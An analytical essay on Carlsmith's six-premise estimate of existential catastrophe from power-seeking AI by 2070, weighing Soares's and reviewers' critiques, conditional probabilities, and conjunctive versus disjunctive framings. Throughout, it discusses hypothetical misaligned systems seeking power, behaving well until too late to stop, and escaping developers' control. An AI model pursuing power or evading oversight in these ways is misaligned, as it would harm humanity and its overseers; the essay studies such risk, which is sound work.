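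The more surprising it is that the earlier premises came true, the more that should raise confidence in the later ones. Many people who reject Yudkowsky's views also expect APS systems by 2070, so the arrival of those systems would be weak evidence for him. Carlsmith gave premises 1 and 2 together a 52% chance, so it wouldn't be very surprising if both came true. Premise 3, at 40%, is the first real test of Yudkowsky's views.

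An example with two invented forecasters shows how much conditioning on earlier premises can matter. The first initially gives a 20% chance to "the grim view", that alignment is very hard and failure nearly always fatal, and the second gives it 5%. They agree that premises 1 and 3 would each be 95% likely if the grim view is right, and that premise 1 would be 60% likely if it is wrong. If it is wrong, the first puts premise 3 at 20% and the second at 35%. Leaving premise 2 aside, both arrive at overall figures close to Carlsmith's, with between 62% and 67% for premise 1 and about 40% for premise 3 given premise 1.

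But once both premises come true, the first forecaster should give the grim view about 65%, and the second only about 18%. If the grim view then makes disempowerment 95% likely, the first forecaster has to give premise 5 at least 62%, while the second can consistently give it 40%. Carlsmith's published numbers don't show which forecaster he resembles more. To find out, one has to ask what he would believe about AI in general if alignment had turned out to be hard.

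Carlsmith asked Soares a version of this question in reverse, proposing an argument with only two steps: advanced AI arrives by 2070, and Yudkowsky and his colleagues, who think doom very likely in that case, are right. A reader can't overlook the common cause in this version. But nearly all the difficulty is now in the second step, and a reader who is unsure about Yudkowsky has no smaller claims to examine.

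Carlsmith's own account suggests that he may have adjusted too little for the earlier premises. He had a general worry that detailed visions of the future like this one usually turn out wrong, and he tried to "hazily incorporate" it into his probabilities. If the first three premises came true, that would be evidence for the vision as a whole, so the worry should have shrunk by the time he reached premises 4 and 5. He may instead have subtracted a similar amount from each premise, which would count the same worry several times, but he doesn't say how he spread it out.

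### Correlation between reviewers

Several people reviewed Carlsmith's report and gave their own probabilities for his premises. In 2023 a LessWrong writer converted these probabilities to log-odds and calculated the correlations between premises. Most were positive, meaning that reviewers who gave one premise a high probability tended to do the same for others. Premises 3 and 5 appeared to go together, as did 2 and 4. The writer suggested that a few broad habits of thought explained this. Somebody who expects sudden jumps in technology, for instance, may think both that alignment will be hard and that a misaligned system could take over quickly.

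The writer warned readers to put almost no trust in the statistics, which came from a handful of people. A more basic problem with using them as evidence that Carlsmith updated too little is that correlation between people measures whether those who are pessimistic about one premise are also pessimistic about another, not how much any one of them would revise their estimate of the second premise on learning that the first was true.

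A correlation between reviewers' answers doesn't show whether they thought the premises depended on one another. If an optimist gave each of six premises 30% and a pessimist gave each 80%, their answers would be perfectly correlated even if both believed the premises were independent and so had no reason to raise a later probability when an earlier premise came true. If everyone gave identical answers, there would be no correlation to measure, even if they all believed the premises depended heavily on one another. The reviewers were also giving conditional probabilities, which can be positively correlated even if each reviewer conditioned perfectly.

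The correlation does matter to an outsider who can't decide which reviewer to believe. Someone who trusts the optimist and the pessimist equally should average their totals, which are under 0.1% and 26%, to get about 13%. Averaging their answers to each premise and then multiplying gives six premises at 55%, or only 2.8%. That is too low because each premise that comes true makes the pessimist more credible, so the outsider should raise the later probabilities to match, as in the two-world example.

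Carlsmith was partly in the outsider's position, since he took other people's opinions seriously and was unsure about his own. The correlations therefore give him some reason to check his later numbers, but we can't tell from them whether he had already adjusted those numbers.

### From a trillion dollars to disempowerment

Carlsmith did accept that his numbers might need changing for one pair of premises. Soares argued that few AI systems would be capable of doing a trillion dollars of damage but not of killing everyone. If capabilities rise quickly, developers might pass through that range in a weekend. Carlsmith was sympathetic and replied that he had been thinking about revising premise 5 to reflect a stronger link between "trillion dollars of damage worlds" and "full disempowerment worlds".

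Raising premise 5 from 40% to 60%, with the rest unchanged, would bring the total from 5.1% to 7.7%. At 80%, the total would be 10.3%.

However, a stronger link between the premises doesn't have to raise the total. Carlsmith's figures imply that, once the first three premises hold, there is a 26% chance of disempowerment, a 39% chance of a trillion-dollar failure that stops short of it, and a 35% chance of neither. If Soares is right about the narrow range, the 39% is too high. If half of it moves to disempowerment, premise 5 rises to 70% and the total to 9%. If half moves to "neither" instead, because fewer systems reach a trillion dollars of damage, premise 5 still rises, to 57%, but premise 4 falls to about 46% and the total stays at 5.1%. Soares thinks the missing probability belongs mostly to disempowerment, which depends on his views about how fast capabilities will grow and how easily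 a very capable AI could win.

They also disagreed about how people would react to a disaster that fell short of disempowerment. Soares expected them to waste the warning. He pointed out that COVID-19 had cost about ten trillion dollars and governments still hadn't stopped gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found this example fairly compelling, but he also mentioned the much smaller nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and in his report he credits such accidents with helping to reduce the use of nuclear power in countries like the United States. If a rogue AI killed 50 million people before anyone contained it, he could imagine research bans and countries threatening to bomb one another's computing centres. Soares allowed that such a disaster might change minds, but he thought an AI was very unlikely to fall in the range of capability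 where one could happen.

Conditioning on the earlier premises gives reasons both to lower and to raise the probability of premise 5. A trillion-dollar failure could frighten governments into acting, which would make disempowerment less likely. But Carlsmith expected a good number of smaller accidents first, so if premise 4 is true, the world has probably already failed to respond to several warnings, which is evidence of the general incompetence he listed as a common cause. His 40% has to balance these two considerations, and a reader who thinks the second is much stronger should give a higher number.

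Even a large correction to the later premises would leave Carlsmith's estimate well below Soares's quick six-step estimate of about 69%. If premises 4 and 5 both rose to 90%, Carlsmith's total would be 16%. If premises 4, 5 and 6 were all certain, it would be 20.8%, the probability he gives to the first three premises together. To get anywhere near 69%, he would have to change his mind about when APS systems will arrive and how hard they are to align. Conditioning gives him little reason to change either view. The premise about timing comes first, so there is no earlier premise to condition it on, and the arrival of APS systems under strong incentives is fairly weak evidence about whether their builders can control the systems' goals.

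## Catastrophe by routes the premises leave out

Even if every conditional probability were correct, Carlsmith's product would leave out cases where AI systems seize power although one of the six premises is false. Those cases can only add to the total, so the product of correct factors is a lower bound on the risk. Carlsmith himself calls his figures "lower bounds" even on the narrow question of catastrophe from power-seeking AI before 2070.

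Carlsmith's question excludes futures where AI gives power to the wrong people, futures where misaligned systems cause a catastrophe without seeking power, and any catastrophe after 2070. These are all reasons to worry about AI, but they don't make his answer to that question too low.

How much other routes to catastrophe could add to his estimate depends on which premises fail in the remaining 95%. The table below divides that 95% by the first premise to turn out false. For example, the figure for incentives is the 65% chance that APS systems become affordable times the 20% chance that, if they do, there won't be strong incentives to build them.

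| First false premise | Probability on Carlsmith's figures | How power-seeking AI could still cause a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines | 35.0% | Systems that fall short of the APS definition seek power |
| 2. Incentives | 13.0% | Somebody builds APS systems anyway |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | 31.2% | Somebody deploys a misaligned system by accident, or bungles an easy problem |
| 4. High-impact failures | 7.3% | Hardly at all |
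| 5. Disempowerment | 8.1% | Only if sharing power with misaligned systems is itself a catastrophe |
| 6. Catastrophe | 0.3% | Not at all, by definition |
| None | 5.1% | All six premises are true |

### Which premises could fail

The last three premises exclude very few routes to catastrophe. Carlsmith notes that a misaligned system could gain power largely by peaceful means, such as selling valuable goods and services, and might do little damage along the way. But the permanent loss of human control would itself do far more than a trillion dollars of damage, so premise 4 would come true in the end. Premise 5 has a slightly larger gap. Carlsmith briefly considers a future where people can't dislodge misaligned systems and end up sharing power with them. If that arrangement lasted and wasted much of the future's potential value, it might be an existential catastrophe without the disempowerment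 of nearly everyone. He doubts it would be stable, though, and if the systems later took the rest of the power, premise 5 would be true after all.

The worlds where premise 1 fails have the largest share of the probability, but most of them look fairly safe. A system that can't plan, or doesn't understand what power would do for it, has no obvious reason to seek power. Carlsmith pictures a world without APS systems as one where programs plan in ways too brittle or narrow to generalise to seizing power. Soares's category of dangerous AI is broader and covers anything that can carry out long and deep enough chains of thought. Much of the difference is in how they use words. Soares thinks that any AI able to design a working nanomachine is already planning in pursuit of an objective, so he would call many systems agentic that other people might not. He also expects the AIs most likely to kill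 everyone to be strategically aware. Most of the systems he fears would therefore satisfy premise 1 as he reads it.

That leaves premises 2 and 3, where Carlsmith looked for gaps. He suggested that researchers might build and deploy APS systems out of scientific curiosity, even without a strong incentive. In August 2025, a LessWrong commenter went further, writing that AI takeover could "easily" happen without strong incentives to build APS systems, and cited this as an example of the report committing the multiple-stage fallacy. The commenter still thought the premise that such incentives will exist was 90% to 95% likely, doubting it mostly because some other kind of AI, perhaps one that narrowly misses the APS definition, might be more competitive by the time APS systems are feasible. An AI that narrowly misses the definition could be almost as dangerous as an APS system, which may be why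 the commenter thought takeover could easily happen in that case.

Premise 3 could fail because the misaligned systems all look so terrible that no company wants to release one. Even then, a laboratory might lose control of a system it was only studying. Soares said in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that this kind of unintentional deployment made up most of the extra risk he saw outside the premises.

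Soares also described a team that deploys its system reluctantly. The team knows the system isn't safe, but a foreign state has a copy and is already using it recklessly, so the team decides that its own release would be the lesser danger. Carlsmith found this "pretty imaginable". His premises already cover it, because he counts competitive pressure among the things that can make a dubious system attractive to deploy. Someone who finds the scenario likely should therefore raise the 40% for premise 3.

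The other gap in premise 3 is that alignment might be easy and people might fail at it anyway. Whether this counts as an outside route depends on what "much harder" means. Suppose making a system safe takes an extra six months, and a company with a rival close behind skips the work. An engineer might call the problem easy. Soares would call it hard enough, since he expects only that nobody will manage to solve it between the first sufficiently capable system and the first reckless deployment. A forecaster can count this scenario inside premise 3 or outside it and get the same total, as long as it isn't left out of both. A forecaster could easily omit it by reading premise 3 strictly when giving it a probability and then thinking of outside routes as exotic accidents.

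Soares attributed the rest of the risk from outside the premises to "weird and surprising violations" of one clause or another in Carlsmith's conditions. Nobody can list these in advance, but they expose a problem with how Carlsmith handled his worry about detailed visions of the future. He lowered the probability of his six premises because of that worry, but a vision can be wrong in a detail and still right about the catastrophe. Some of the probability he removed should therefore have gone to catastrophes he hadn't described. He made only a small allowance for scenarios that don't fit the premises.

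### How much the outside routes add

Carlsmith would add "a percentage point or two" for these routes, which brings his estimate to between 6% and 7%. He called the adjustment "especially unprincipled". One check is to calculate the risk it implies in worlds where premise 2 or 3 is the first to fail. Those worlds have a combined probability of 44% on his figures, so if they contain the added one or two points of risk, between 2% and 5% of them end in catastrophe. By comparison, his figures imply a 25% chance of catastrophe when the first three premises are all true.

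He was willing to consider a larger allowance. He told Soares that he didn't think the scenarios that "slip through the cracks" came close to making up more than half of the risk, and he had told Bensinger much the same earlier that year. This was a rough ceiling rather than an estimate, but it limits how far outside routes could move him. If the product covers only part of the risk, then:

total risk = product ÷ (1 − share of the risk that lies outside the premises)

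If half the risk lies outside the premises, the total is 10.3%. Carlsmith also said he hadn't heard of any strong candidates that might plausibly account for more than two thirds of the risk. If two thirds of the risk lay outside the premises, the total would be 15.4%. About 93% of the risk would have to lie outside them to raise the total from 5.1% to Soares's 77%.

The individual gaps are too small for that. Even if a world without strong incentives were exactly as dangerous as one with them, dropping premise 2 would raise the total only to 6.4%. Carlsmith's own figures suggest a much smaller increase. His three-premise version leaves out the condition about incentives, and if its last premise is equally likely with or without strong incentives, the worlds that lack them add about 0.4 percentage points.

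Bungled alignment matters more, because Carlsmith's estimates imply a 31% chance that premise 3 is the first to fail. If a tenth of those cases ended in catastrophe, the total risk would be 8.3%. A reader who thinks most companies will be careless might well accept a figure like that. If the danger didn't depend at all on strong incentives or hard alignment, both premises could be dropped and the total would be 16%. That is a generous upper limit for anyone who accepts Carlsmith's other numbers, since few people on either side believe that easy alignment would be no help at all.

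Even on the absurd assumption that every world where premise 2 or 3 is the first to fail ends in catastrophe, the total would be only 49%. Reaching 77% would also require catastrophe in about four fifths of the worlds where APS systems never become affordable.

Soares's 77% is the product of his own probabilities for the premises in Carlsmith's three-premise version (85%, 95% and 95%), so it doesn't depend on outside routes. The 72-point gap between his figure and Carlsmith's therefore comes entirely from the probabilities the two men gave to premises, and any risk from outside routes would be added to the 77%. Those routes can add at most 23 points, so they account for less than a quarter of the total risk as he sees it. He thought his numbers were probably a little low even for the premises, and raising them would leave less room for outside routes.

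The forecaster Eli Lifland, who reviewed Carlsmith's report, also saw some risk outside the premises. His probabilities for the six premises multiply to 30%, but he put the chance of any existential catastrophe caused by AI at roughly 35% to 40%. The extra 5 to 10 points are at most about a quarter of his total, and some of them presumably come from human misuse of AI, which Carlsmith deliberately left out. Lifland, like Soares, is above Carlsmith's 5% mostly because he assigns higher probabilities to the premises.

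### Soares's disjunctive case

In July 2022, Soares posted *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* under the username So8res. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with broad abilities at or above the human level. People often told him that his story needed a long run of unlikely events to end in disaster. He answered that most possible outcomes are disastrous and that avoiding them is the hard part. He put the chance of ruin in our lifetimes above 90%, which isn't directly comparable with an estimate for 2070.

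The post groups what has to go right under three headings. The state of the world has to allow a rescue, so a leading organisation must know of a workable way to use AGI to prevent disaster and have time to carry it out. Researchers have to solve alignment and see every lethal problem early enough to deal with it. The organisation also has to function well internally. For instance, its managers must be able to tell a real alignment solution from a fake one, and its staff mustn't leak the technology. Failure on any of these points could be enough for ruin, though Soares grants that they "aren't totally disjunctive", since a very good technical solution might make up for poor coordination.

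The EA Forum entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* presents Carlsmith's report as an example of a conjunctive model and this post as an example of a disjunctive one. It adds that real disasters can mix the two, so that one happens if C1 and C2 are both true, or if C3 is true. A route that avoids one of Carlsmith's premises entirely would be a C3. But most of the failures Soares lists are different ways of making those premises true. A company that mistakes a fake alignment solution for a real one is about to deploy a misaligned system that looks attractive, which is the situation in premise 3. If the technology leaks, more organisations can deploy such systems, which makes premise 4 more likely. A shortage of time makes both premises more likely.

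Soares's model also has much the same scope as Carlsmith's. He leaves out misuse and assumes that people have "an actual alignment problem to face" under some time pressure, which takes much of premises 1 and 3 for granted. Some of the failures he describes could still happen where alignment is easy by Carlsmith's standard, as when an organisation has a good solution available but its managers choose a bad one. Carlsmith had already mentioned this kind of bungled alignment to Soares as a possible gap.

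Having many ways to satisfy a premise is a good reason to give it a high probability. But once the premise is certain, more ways of satisfying it can't raise the overall estimate, because the other premises must still hold. A reader persuaded by Soares's list to treat premises 3 and 4 as certain would arrive at 20% if they kept Carlsmith's other numbers.

Premise 5 and the date would then be the main things keeping the estimate low. A commenter under Soares's post objected that the model assumes, without stating it as a premise, that an early rogue AI would almost certainly defeat humanity. Bensinger replied that human scientific ability is a poor, accidental by-product of evolution, and that AI should be able to far surpass it. He pointed to AlphaGo Zero, which overtook some 2,500 years of human thought about Go after playing against itself for about 72 hours. If he is right, Carlsmith's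 40% for premise 5 is too low, however many routes lead to a rogue AI.

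## Whether survival also requires several things to go right

Carlsmith's premises list what has to go wrong. Soares thinks it is at least as natural to list what has to go right. He also thinks a forecaster who hedges on every item will conclude that the outcome is unlikely, whichever list they use. Carlsmith had already rephrased the argument in terms of survival, in the same appendix as the three-premise version, but Soares didn't think this answered the objection.

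### The positively phrased appendix

The six-step survival version in Carlsmith's appendix begins with a 35% chance that nobody will be able to build APS systems affordably before 2070. If somebody can, there is a 20% chance that strong incentives to do so will be missing. If the incentives are there too, there is a 60% chance that alignment won't be much harder than the alternative, and the remaining steps get 35%, 60% and 5%. Each figure is 100% minus its counterpart in the original argument. Any one of the six is enough to avoid the catastrophe, so their contributions add up:

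P(avoiding catastrophe) = 35% + (65% × 20%) + (65% × 80% × 60%) + … ≈ 95%

A three-step survival version, with 35%, 65% and 80%, also gives about 95%.

Restating a six-step argument for catastrophe in terms of survival leaves survival disjunctive, because catastrophe requires all six things to happen and survival requires only that at least one of them doesn't. Soares pointed out in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that if hedging each step towards 50% pushes the estimate of catastrophe towards 1 in 64, it also pushes the estimate of survival towards 63 in 64. With three steps, the survival figure is 7 in 8. He was not reassured by seeing a 5% chance of catastrophe restated as a 95% chance of survival.

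Carlsmith replied that the positive version was mainly aimed at a different bias. Some people feel that it's virtuous to be sceptical and give low probabilities to claims whatever they are, a habit that rephrasing can expose. Suppose a forecaster agrees with all of Carlsmith's numbers but takes five percentage points off every claim out of scepticism. The risk comes out at 3.0% with the original wording, but at 8.4% with the positive wording, where the five points come off every reason to expect survival.

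Soares worried that probability estimates get pulled towards the middle, and rephrasing the question can't expose that. Someone who says 80% when the evidence supports 90% will say 20% instead of 10% when asked the opposite question, so the two answers are consistent even though both are wrong. Carlsmith also chose the positive figures to match the negative ones, so the appendix doesn't test for scepticism either.

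### Soares's three conditions

Soares offered a survival argument that really is conjunctive. He wrote that humanity will reach 2070 alive only if it has at least twenty years to prepare, the technical alignment problem is "pretty easy", and the research culture pays competent attention to alignment. Someone trying to be reasonably uncertain might give these conditions 50%, 75% and 60%, which makes survival only 22.5% likely. Soares said these weren't his own numbers. He wanted to show that assigning moderate probabilities in this way produces a low risk from Carlsmith's list and a high risk from this one, and that a forecaster should have to reconcile the two.

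Carlsmith found the example helpful but didn't accept that survival needs all three conditions. People might survive with less than twenty years' warning, and a research community that wasn't very competent might still solve a fairly easy problem. He thought the argument would mostly depend on the probability that all three are needed, which "pretty clearly shouldn't be 100%". He also wasn't sure what that probability would mean, because a forecaster who gives people a decent chance of surviving without one of the conditions has already denied that they need it.

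A simpler approach is to skip that question and estimate the chance of survival in each kind of world, including those where a condition fails. The shares in the table below follow from Soares's figures if each figure is read as conditional on the ones before it, but the survival chances are made up.

| World | Share of the probability | Assumed chance of survival | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
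| All three conditions hold | 22.5% | 100% | 22.5% |
| Less than twenty years to prepare | 50.0% | 20% | 10.0% |
| Enough time, but alignment is hard | 12.5% | 40% | 5.0% |
| Enough time and easy alignment, but a poor research culture | 15.0% | 60% | 9.0% |
| Total | 100% | | 46.5% |

With these numbers, survival is about twice as likely as the bare product suggests. The first row is generous, since three favourable conditions don't guarantee a good outcome, but lowering it to 80% only reduces the total to 42%, still far below Carlsmith's 95%. Even with the first row at 100%, reaching 95% with Soares's shares would require people to survive in about 94% of the worlds where at least one condition fails. The example therefore challenges an optimist who accepts the 50%, 75% and 60%, but an optimist could reject those numbers.

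The deadline causes another problem. If nobody can build APS systems before 2070, such systems can't wipe people out by then, even if alignment is hard and researchers are careless. Carlsmith gave a 35% chance that nobody will be able to build them by then, which is already more than 22.5%.

Soares's estimate also relies on this route. His 77% risk estimate leaves a 23% chance of survival, and 15 points of that come from APS systems not arriving in time. The other two premises contribute about four points each. His survival estimate is therefore just as disjunctive as Carlsmith's, and it is low because he assigned a 95% probability to each of those two premises.

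In a later discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter called violet hour argued that, on Soares's list, failing any one condition is enough for doom. Someone defending the list therefore has to show that doom is likely with under twenty years to prepare, even if alignment is pretty easy and a competent community is working on it, and then make a similar case for each of the other two conditions. The commenter called this "A Conjunctive Case for the Disjunctive Case for Doom" and wasn't more than 90% confident of doom in that first scenario. The other person in the exchange replied that the twenty-year figure was a distraction, because there might be only two years.

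Surviving on two years' notice does look much harder than surviving on nineteen, so that answer brings the condition closer to being a real requirement. But people will probably have more than two years. A pessimist could set stricter conditions that probably won't be met, but people might survive without them.

### Avoiding catastrophe and reaching safety

Lifland made a related complaint in his review of Carlsmith's report. Good players of strategy board games, he wrote, think about "win conditions", positions from which they can be fairly confident of winning. He thought people should approach AI the same way and estimate the chance that the world reaches a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely. In his final state, aligned systems are in place and there is almost no chance that anyone will build a misaligned one that destabilizes the situation. An intermediate state might be one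 where the major developers have agreed to slow down, safe and limited AIs watch for dangerous ones, and alignment research is moving quickly.

Carlsmith's premises instead concern whether a bad event happens. Lifland accepted that this should give the same answer in principle, but he expected it to make people's estimates too low. A reader considering the premises tends to imagine a particular system, or group of systems, and wonder whether it would take over. It is harder to imagine a world where no developer anywhere deploys a system that could take over. If such a world is hard to bring about, some of the premises deserve very high probabilities, which people are reluctant to give.

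The forum post *AI Doom Is Not (Only) Disjunctive* breaks the risk from the first AGI project into four steps: the system has goals that give it a reason to take over (35%), its builders fail to align it (25%), they let it reach the outside world (75%), and it is powerful enough to succeed (80%). The product is 5.25%. But people will probably build many such systems, and each has to turn out safe, so the post's overall estimate is higher, at about 25%.

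Between five and six projects, each with a 5.25% risk, would produce that total if their outcomes were independent. The author expects far more projects than that, but also expects their outcomes to be highly correlated and the risk to fall as developers gain experience. The same person can therefore consistently call the risk conjunctive for one project and disjunctive across all of them. Carlsmith's fourth and fifth premises already cover everyone's systems together, so a reader who answers them with one laboratory in mind will give a number that is too low.

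Carlsmith thought asking about good final states was too broad for his purposes, because it brings in human misuse of AI, mediocre futures and disasters unrelated to AI. He agreed that it matters whether the world reaches a point where nobody deploys systems that disempower humanity, and that the report could have stressed this more. Lifland conceded that disasters unrelated to AI were out of scope, but still wanted to know which states would be stable enough to prevent a catastrophe.

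His complaint is strongest for estimates without an end date, because even a small yearly risk adds up and people eventually need some lasting protection. Carlsmith's estimate only runs to 2070, and people may not need lasting protection to survive until then. The world could reach 2070 with no solution and after several near misses, and that would still count as survival in the estimate.

### The same charge against the pessimists

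A long list of things that must go right can make survival look too unlikely, just as a long list of things that must go wrong can make catastrophe look too unlikely. Zack M. Davis raised this point against the pessimists in *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a dialogue between the pessimist Doomimir and the more hopeful Simplicia.

Doomimir argues that developers can correct a misaligned AI only while it is weaker than they are, so alignment has to hold the first time the AI becomes stronger. If two dozen things differ at that point, and the developers have foreseen three quarters of them and prepared a solution for each, some of those solutions will still fail, and the developers will have no solution prepared for the rest.

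Simplicia asks whether this is the multiple-stage fallacy. If somebody splits a claim into 24 parts and a forecaster gives each part 95%, treating them as independent, the whole claim gets only 29%. If the right answer was 90%, each part would have needed about 99.6%, which few people would dare to give. Simplicia takes this as a sign that the parts weren't really independent and that the split was a poor one. Someone could have used the same method to argue that AI would never make pictures people enjoy, since it would have to get hands, birds, composition and colour right. Doomimir calls the question stupid and doesn't answer it.

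It deserved an answer, because the combined probability depends heavily on how the parts are related. If each of the 24 changes has a 95% chance of going well on its own, the chance that all of them do could be anywhere from zero to 95%. It would be 95% if all 24 outcomes depended on the same fact, such as whether the AI had learned what its developers meant. The 29% figure is correct only if the changes are independent, and Doomimir gives no reason to think they are.

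A reader of the dialogue objected that early image generators were terrible, and that developers could keep improving them because a bad picture does very little harm. The comparison with pictures is good evidence that one method can solve many apparently separate problems, but not that the method works the first time.

The example of the AI company that has already dealt with three problems comes from a reply to this dialogue. The company's record supports Doomimir if it fixed the problems after they appeared, and Simplicia if it foresaw them. If the way a system works had kept it from ever having small problems, that would also support Simplicia, though the commenter thought it should make people only slightly more hopeful.

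Another reply questioned whether the critical moment has to come at all. If methods of controlling AI improve along with its abilities, a system that could have escaped today's safeguards might not escape those of its own time. People could then survive without passing Doomimir's test. The commenter admitted that controlling a superintelligent AI on a normal development schedule looks about as doubtful as aligning one, but control is a route to survival that the two dozen changes leave out.

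In the 2022 post he published as So8res, Soares imagined a reader accusing him of the "dual fallacy" of multiplying the chances of several successes that are probably correlated. He agreed that they were correlated and that the chance of survival is higher than the product. He argued that a civilisation that can solve one of these problems can probably solve others, so however long the list, the chance of survival should be at least the chance that he is wrong about how competent humanity will be.

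This is a good defence, but it means that the length of the list adds very little support to his argument. The post lists about fifteen separate requirements. Giving each a 90% chance and multiplying would make survival 21% likely, but by Soares's own account nobody should multiply them this way. His confidence that ruin is more than 90% likely depends mainly on his judgement that humanity won't quickly become much more competent about AGI than it is about everything else. As evidence, he cites the American government's handling of COVID-19, including restrictions on private testing. This is relevant, but a reader who thinks governments would take a rogue AI more seriously than a virus has an equally direct reason to disagree.

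Some requirements on the list also barely lower the estimated chance of survival. *AI Doom Is Not (Only) Disjunctive* puts the probability that a workable plan for deploying AGI safely exists at more than 95% if the other requirements are met. The post regards another requirement, that people work on alignment and have a central part in developing AI, as more or less met already.

Adding up probabilities can mislead as well. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum describes a "reverse multiple-stage fallacy", in which someone lists many separate ways for an event to happen, slightly overestimates the probability of each, and adds them together. Suppose there are twenty mutually exclusive routes to a disaster, each with a true probability of 1%. A forecaster who assigns each route 3%, because that sounds modest, will put the total at 60% instead of 20%.

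According to the post, it is rare to see anyone do this sum openly. More often, people just call a case disjunctive and leave the listener to imagine a large total. A disjunctive argument is still wrong only if someone has overestimated the parts. But calling a risk disjunctive or conjunctive doesn't determine how large it is.

### What would settle it

Logic alone can't determine whether survival or catastrophe is the conjunctive outcome, because it's easy to describe either as requiring several things to happen. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) divides the ways AI could kill everyone into five categories, based on who intends the killing: states, other institutions, individuals, the AI itself or nobody. The categories cover every case, so survival requires avoiding all five, which Critch and Tsimerman call a tautology. If each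 had an independent 1% chance of happening, the chance of survival would still be about 95%.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, do the opposite and describe four ways for humanity to survive into the far future: technical barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, people ban the research, powerful AIs have goals that don't lead them to destroy humanity, or people can reliably detect and disable AIs whose goals do. Destruction requires all four to fail. A forecaster who gives each a 50% chance of working, given that the previous ones failed, gets a risk of about 6%. If each chance is 10% instead, the risk is about 66%.

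Leonard Dung, a philosopher at Ruhr University Bochum, pointed out that this calculation gives an upper bound on the risk because it can miss ways to survive, whereas Carlsmith's gives a lower bound. His example of a way to survive that it could miss is a world in which many powerful misaligned AIs keep one another from taking over. He suggested making both kinds of estimate and treating any conflict between them as evidence of a mistake. In their reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accepted that their method gives an upper bound but doubted that it was far too high, because they think their list covers most of the plausible ways to survive.

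The bounds hold only if the individual probabilities are right. A forecaster who cautiously assigns 50% to each of four failures gets a 6% risk, but that isn't an upper bound if the evidence supports 80% for each, which would make the risk 41%. The two methods are also comparable only if they cover the same period, and Carlsmith's estimate stops at 2070, while the survival stories extend into the far future.

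Dung's test would be most useful on a world for which Soares's list and Carlsmith's premises imply different outcomes. Suppose alignment is pretty easy, but the people building AI are careless. If Soares's third condition is a real requirement, this world ends in catastrophe. But Carlsmith's premise 3 is false in this world, and he writes that if he learned that any of his premises was false he would feel "a *lot* less worried", at least for the next half-century. The small allowance he makes for missed scenarios implies that only a few per cent of such worlds end in catastrophe.

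Whether Carlsmith or Soares is closer to the truth depends largely on whether people get another chance after a serious mistake. Carlsmith can imagine misaligned systems stealing money or seizing infrastructure before people contain them and respond with product recalls, new laws and international agreements. One successful correction may then be enough, even if many things have gone wrong. He adds that corrections could fail if AI improves very quickly, if safer systems can't compete with riskier ones, or if misaligned systems behave well until it is too late to stop them. If people usually can't recover from the first serious mistake, as Soares expects, survival does require getting several things right at once.

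## What the reviewers' and superforecasters' numbers show

While defending his draft in 2021, Carlsmith doubted that people whose estimates were far from his 5% would accept his probabilities for the premises and object only to multiplying them. He expected that "a lot of it comes down to substantive disagreement about the premises". Critics might also see much of the risk in scenarios outside the six premises, though he didn't think those made up more than half of it. Reviewers and professional forecasters have since given their own probabilities for the premises, so readers can check his prediction.

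### The published reviews

Open Philanthropy asked a range of people to review the report and published twelve of the reviews and a table of the reviewers' probabilities. Its questionnaire, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, asked for rough subjective probabilities, on the grounds that even rough ones are better than words like "plausible". The table below covers seven of the reviewers and Carlsmith. The last column gives each person's reported overall probability of catastrophe by 2070.

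| Reviewer | 1. Timelines | 2. Incentives | 3. Alignment difficulty | 4. High-impact failures | 5. Disempowerment | 6. Catastrophe | Product | Reported overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
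| Anonymous engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% | 2% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5.1% | 5% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11% | 12% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |

Soares, who answered the three-premise version, put the risk above 77%, nearly four million times Thorstad's 0.00002%, so the method allows very different answers. Thorstad's total is so small mainly because of the 0.1% for alignment difficulty and the 0.5% for disempowerment. If both were 40%, as in Carlsmith's estimate, the total would be 0.7%. One reader of the reviews guffawed at Thorstad's figure. Another pointed out that extreme probabilities are fine in principle, since among millions of distinct possibilities most must be very unlikely.

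Nine reviewers gave probabilities for all six premises. Of these 54 probabilities, only ten are between 40% and 60%, while 34 are above 60%. This is hard to reconcile with the strong form of Soares's argument, in which people assign about 50% to every step. However, when each reviewer's six probabilities are multiplied together, the median result is 3.5%, which is not very far above the 1.6% that would result from assigning 50% to every premise. Reviewers shifting their estimates slightly towards 50% could produce that median, but so could honest disagreement.

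These reviewers are also a poor sample of expert opinion. In a comment on *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, someone involved in the project explained that Open Philanthropy had approached a few of them because it expected them to disagree with the report, in one direction or the other. It chose others as thoughtful people from different backgrounds, and it didn't prioritize mainstream machine-learning researchers.

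These numbers seem to support Carlsmith's prediction. Nobody accepts all six of his probabilities and rejects only their product, and every reviewer whose total is far from 5% gives at least one premise a very different probability than he does. Lifland and Kokotajlo put alignment difficulty at 75%, while he puts it at 40%. Aschenbrenner agrees with Carlsmith about premises 2, 3 and 4, but his total is a tenth of Carlsmith's because they differ on the other three.

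### Products and direct estimates

The last two columns of the table nearly match for everyone except Kokotajlo, but at least some reviewers got their overall probability by multiplying their probabilities for the stages. Asked for an overall probability, Lifland wrote out the six numbers and their product, 30%. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, said in a comment on the reviews that his 0.4% was only what his answers implied. The match would be good evidence against the charge if the reviewers had estimated the overall risk separately.

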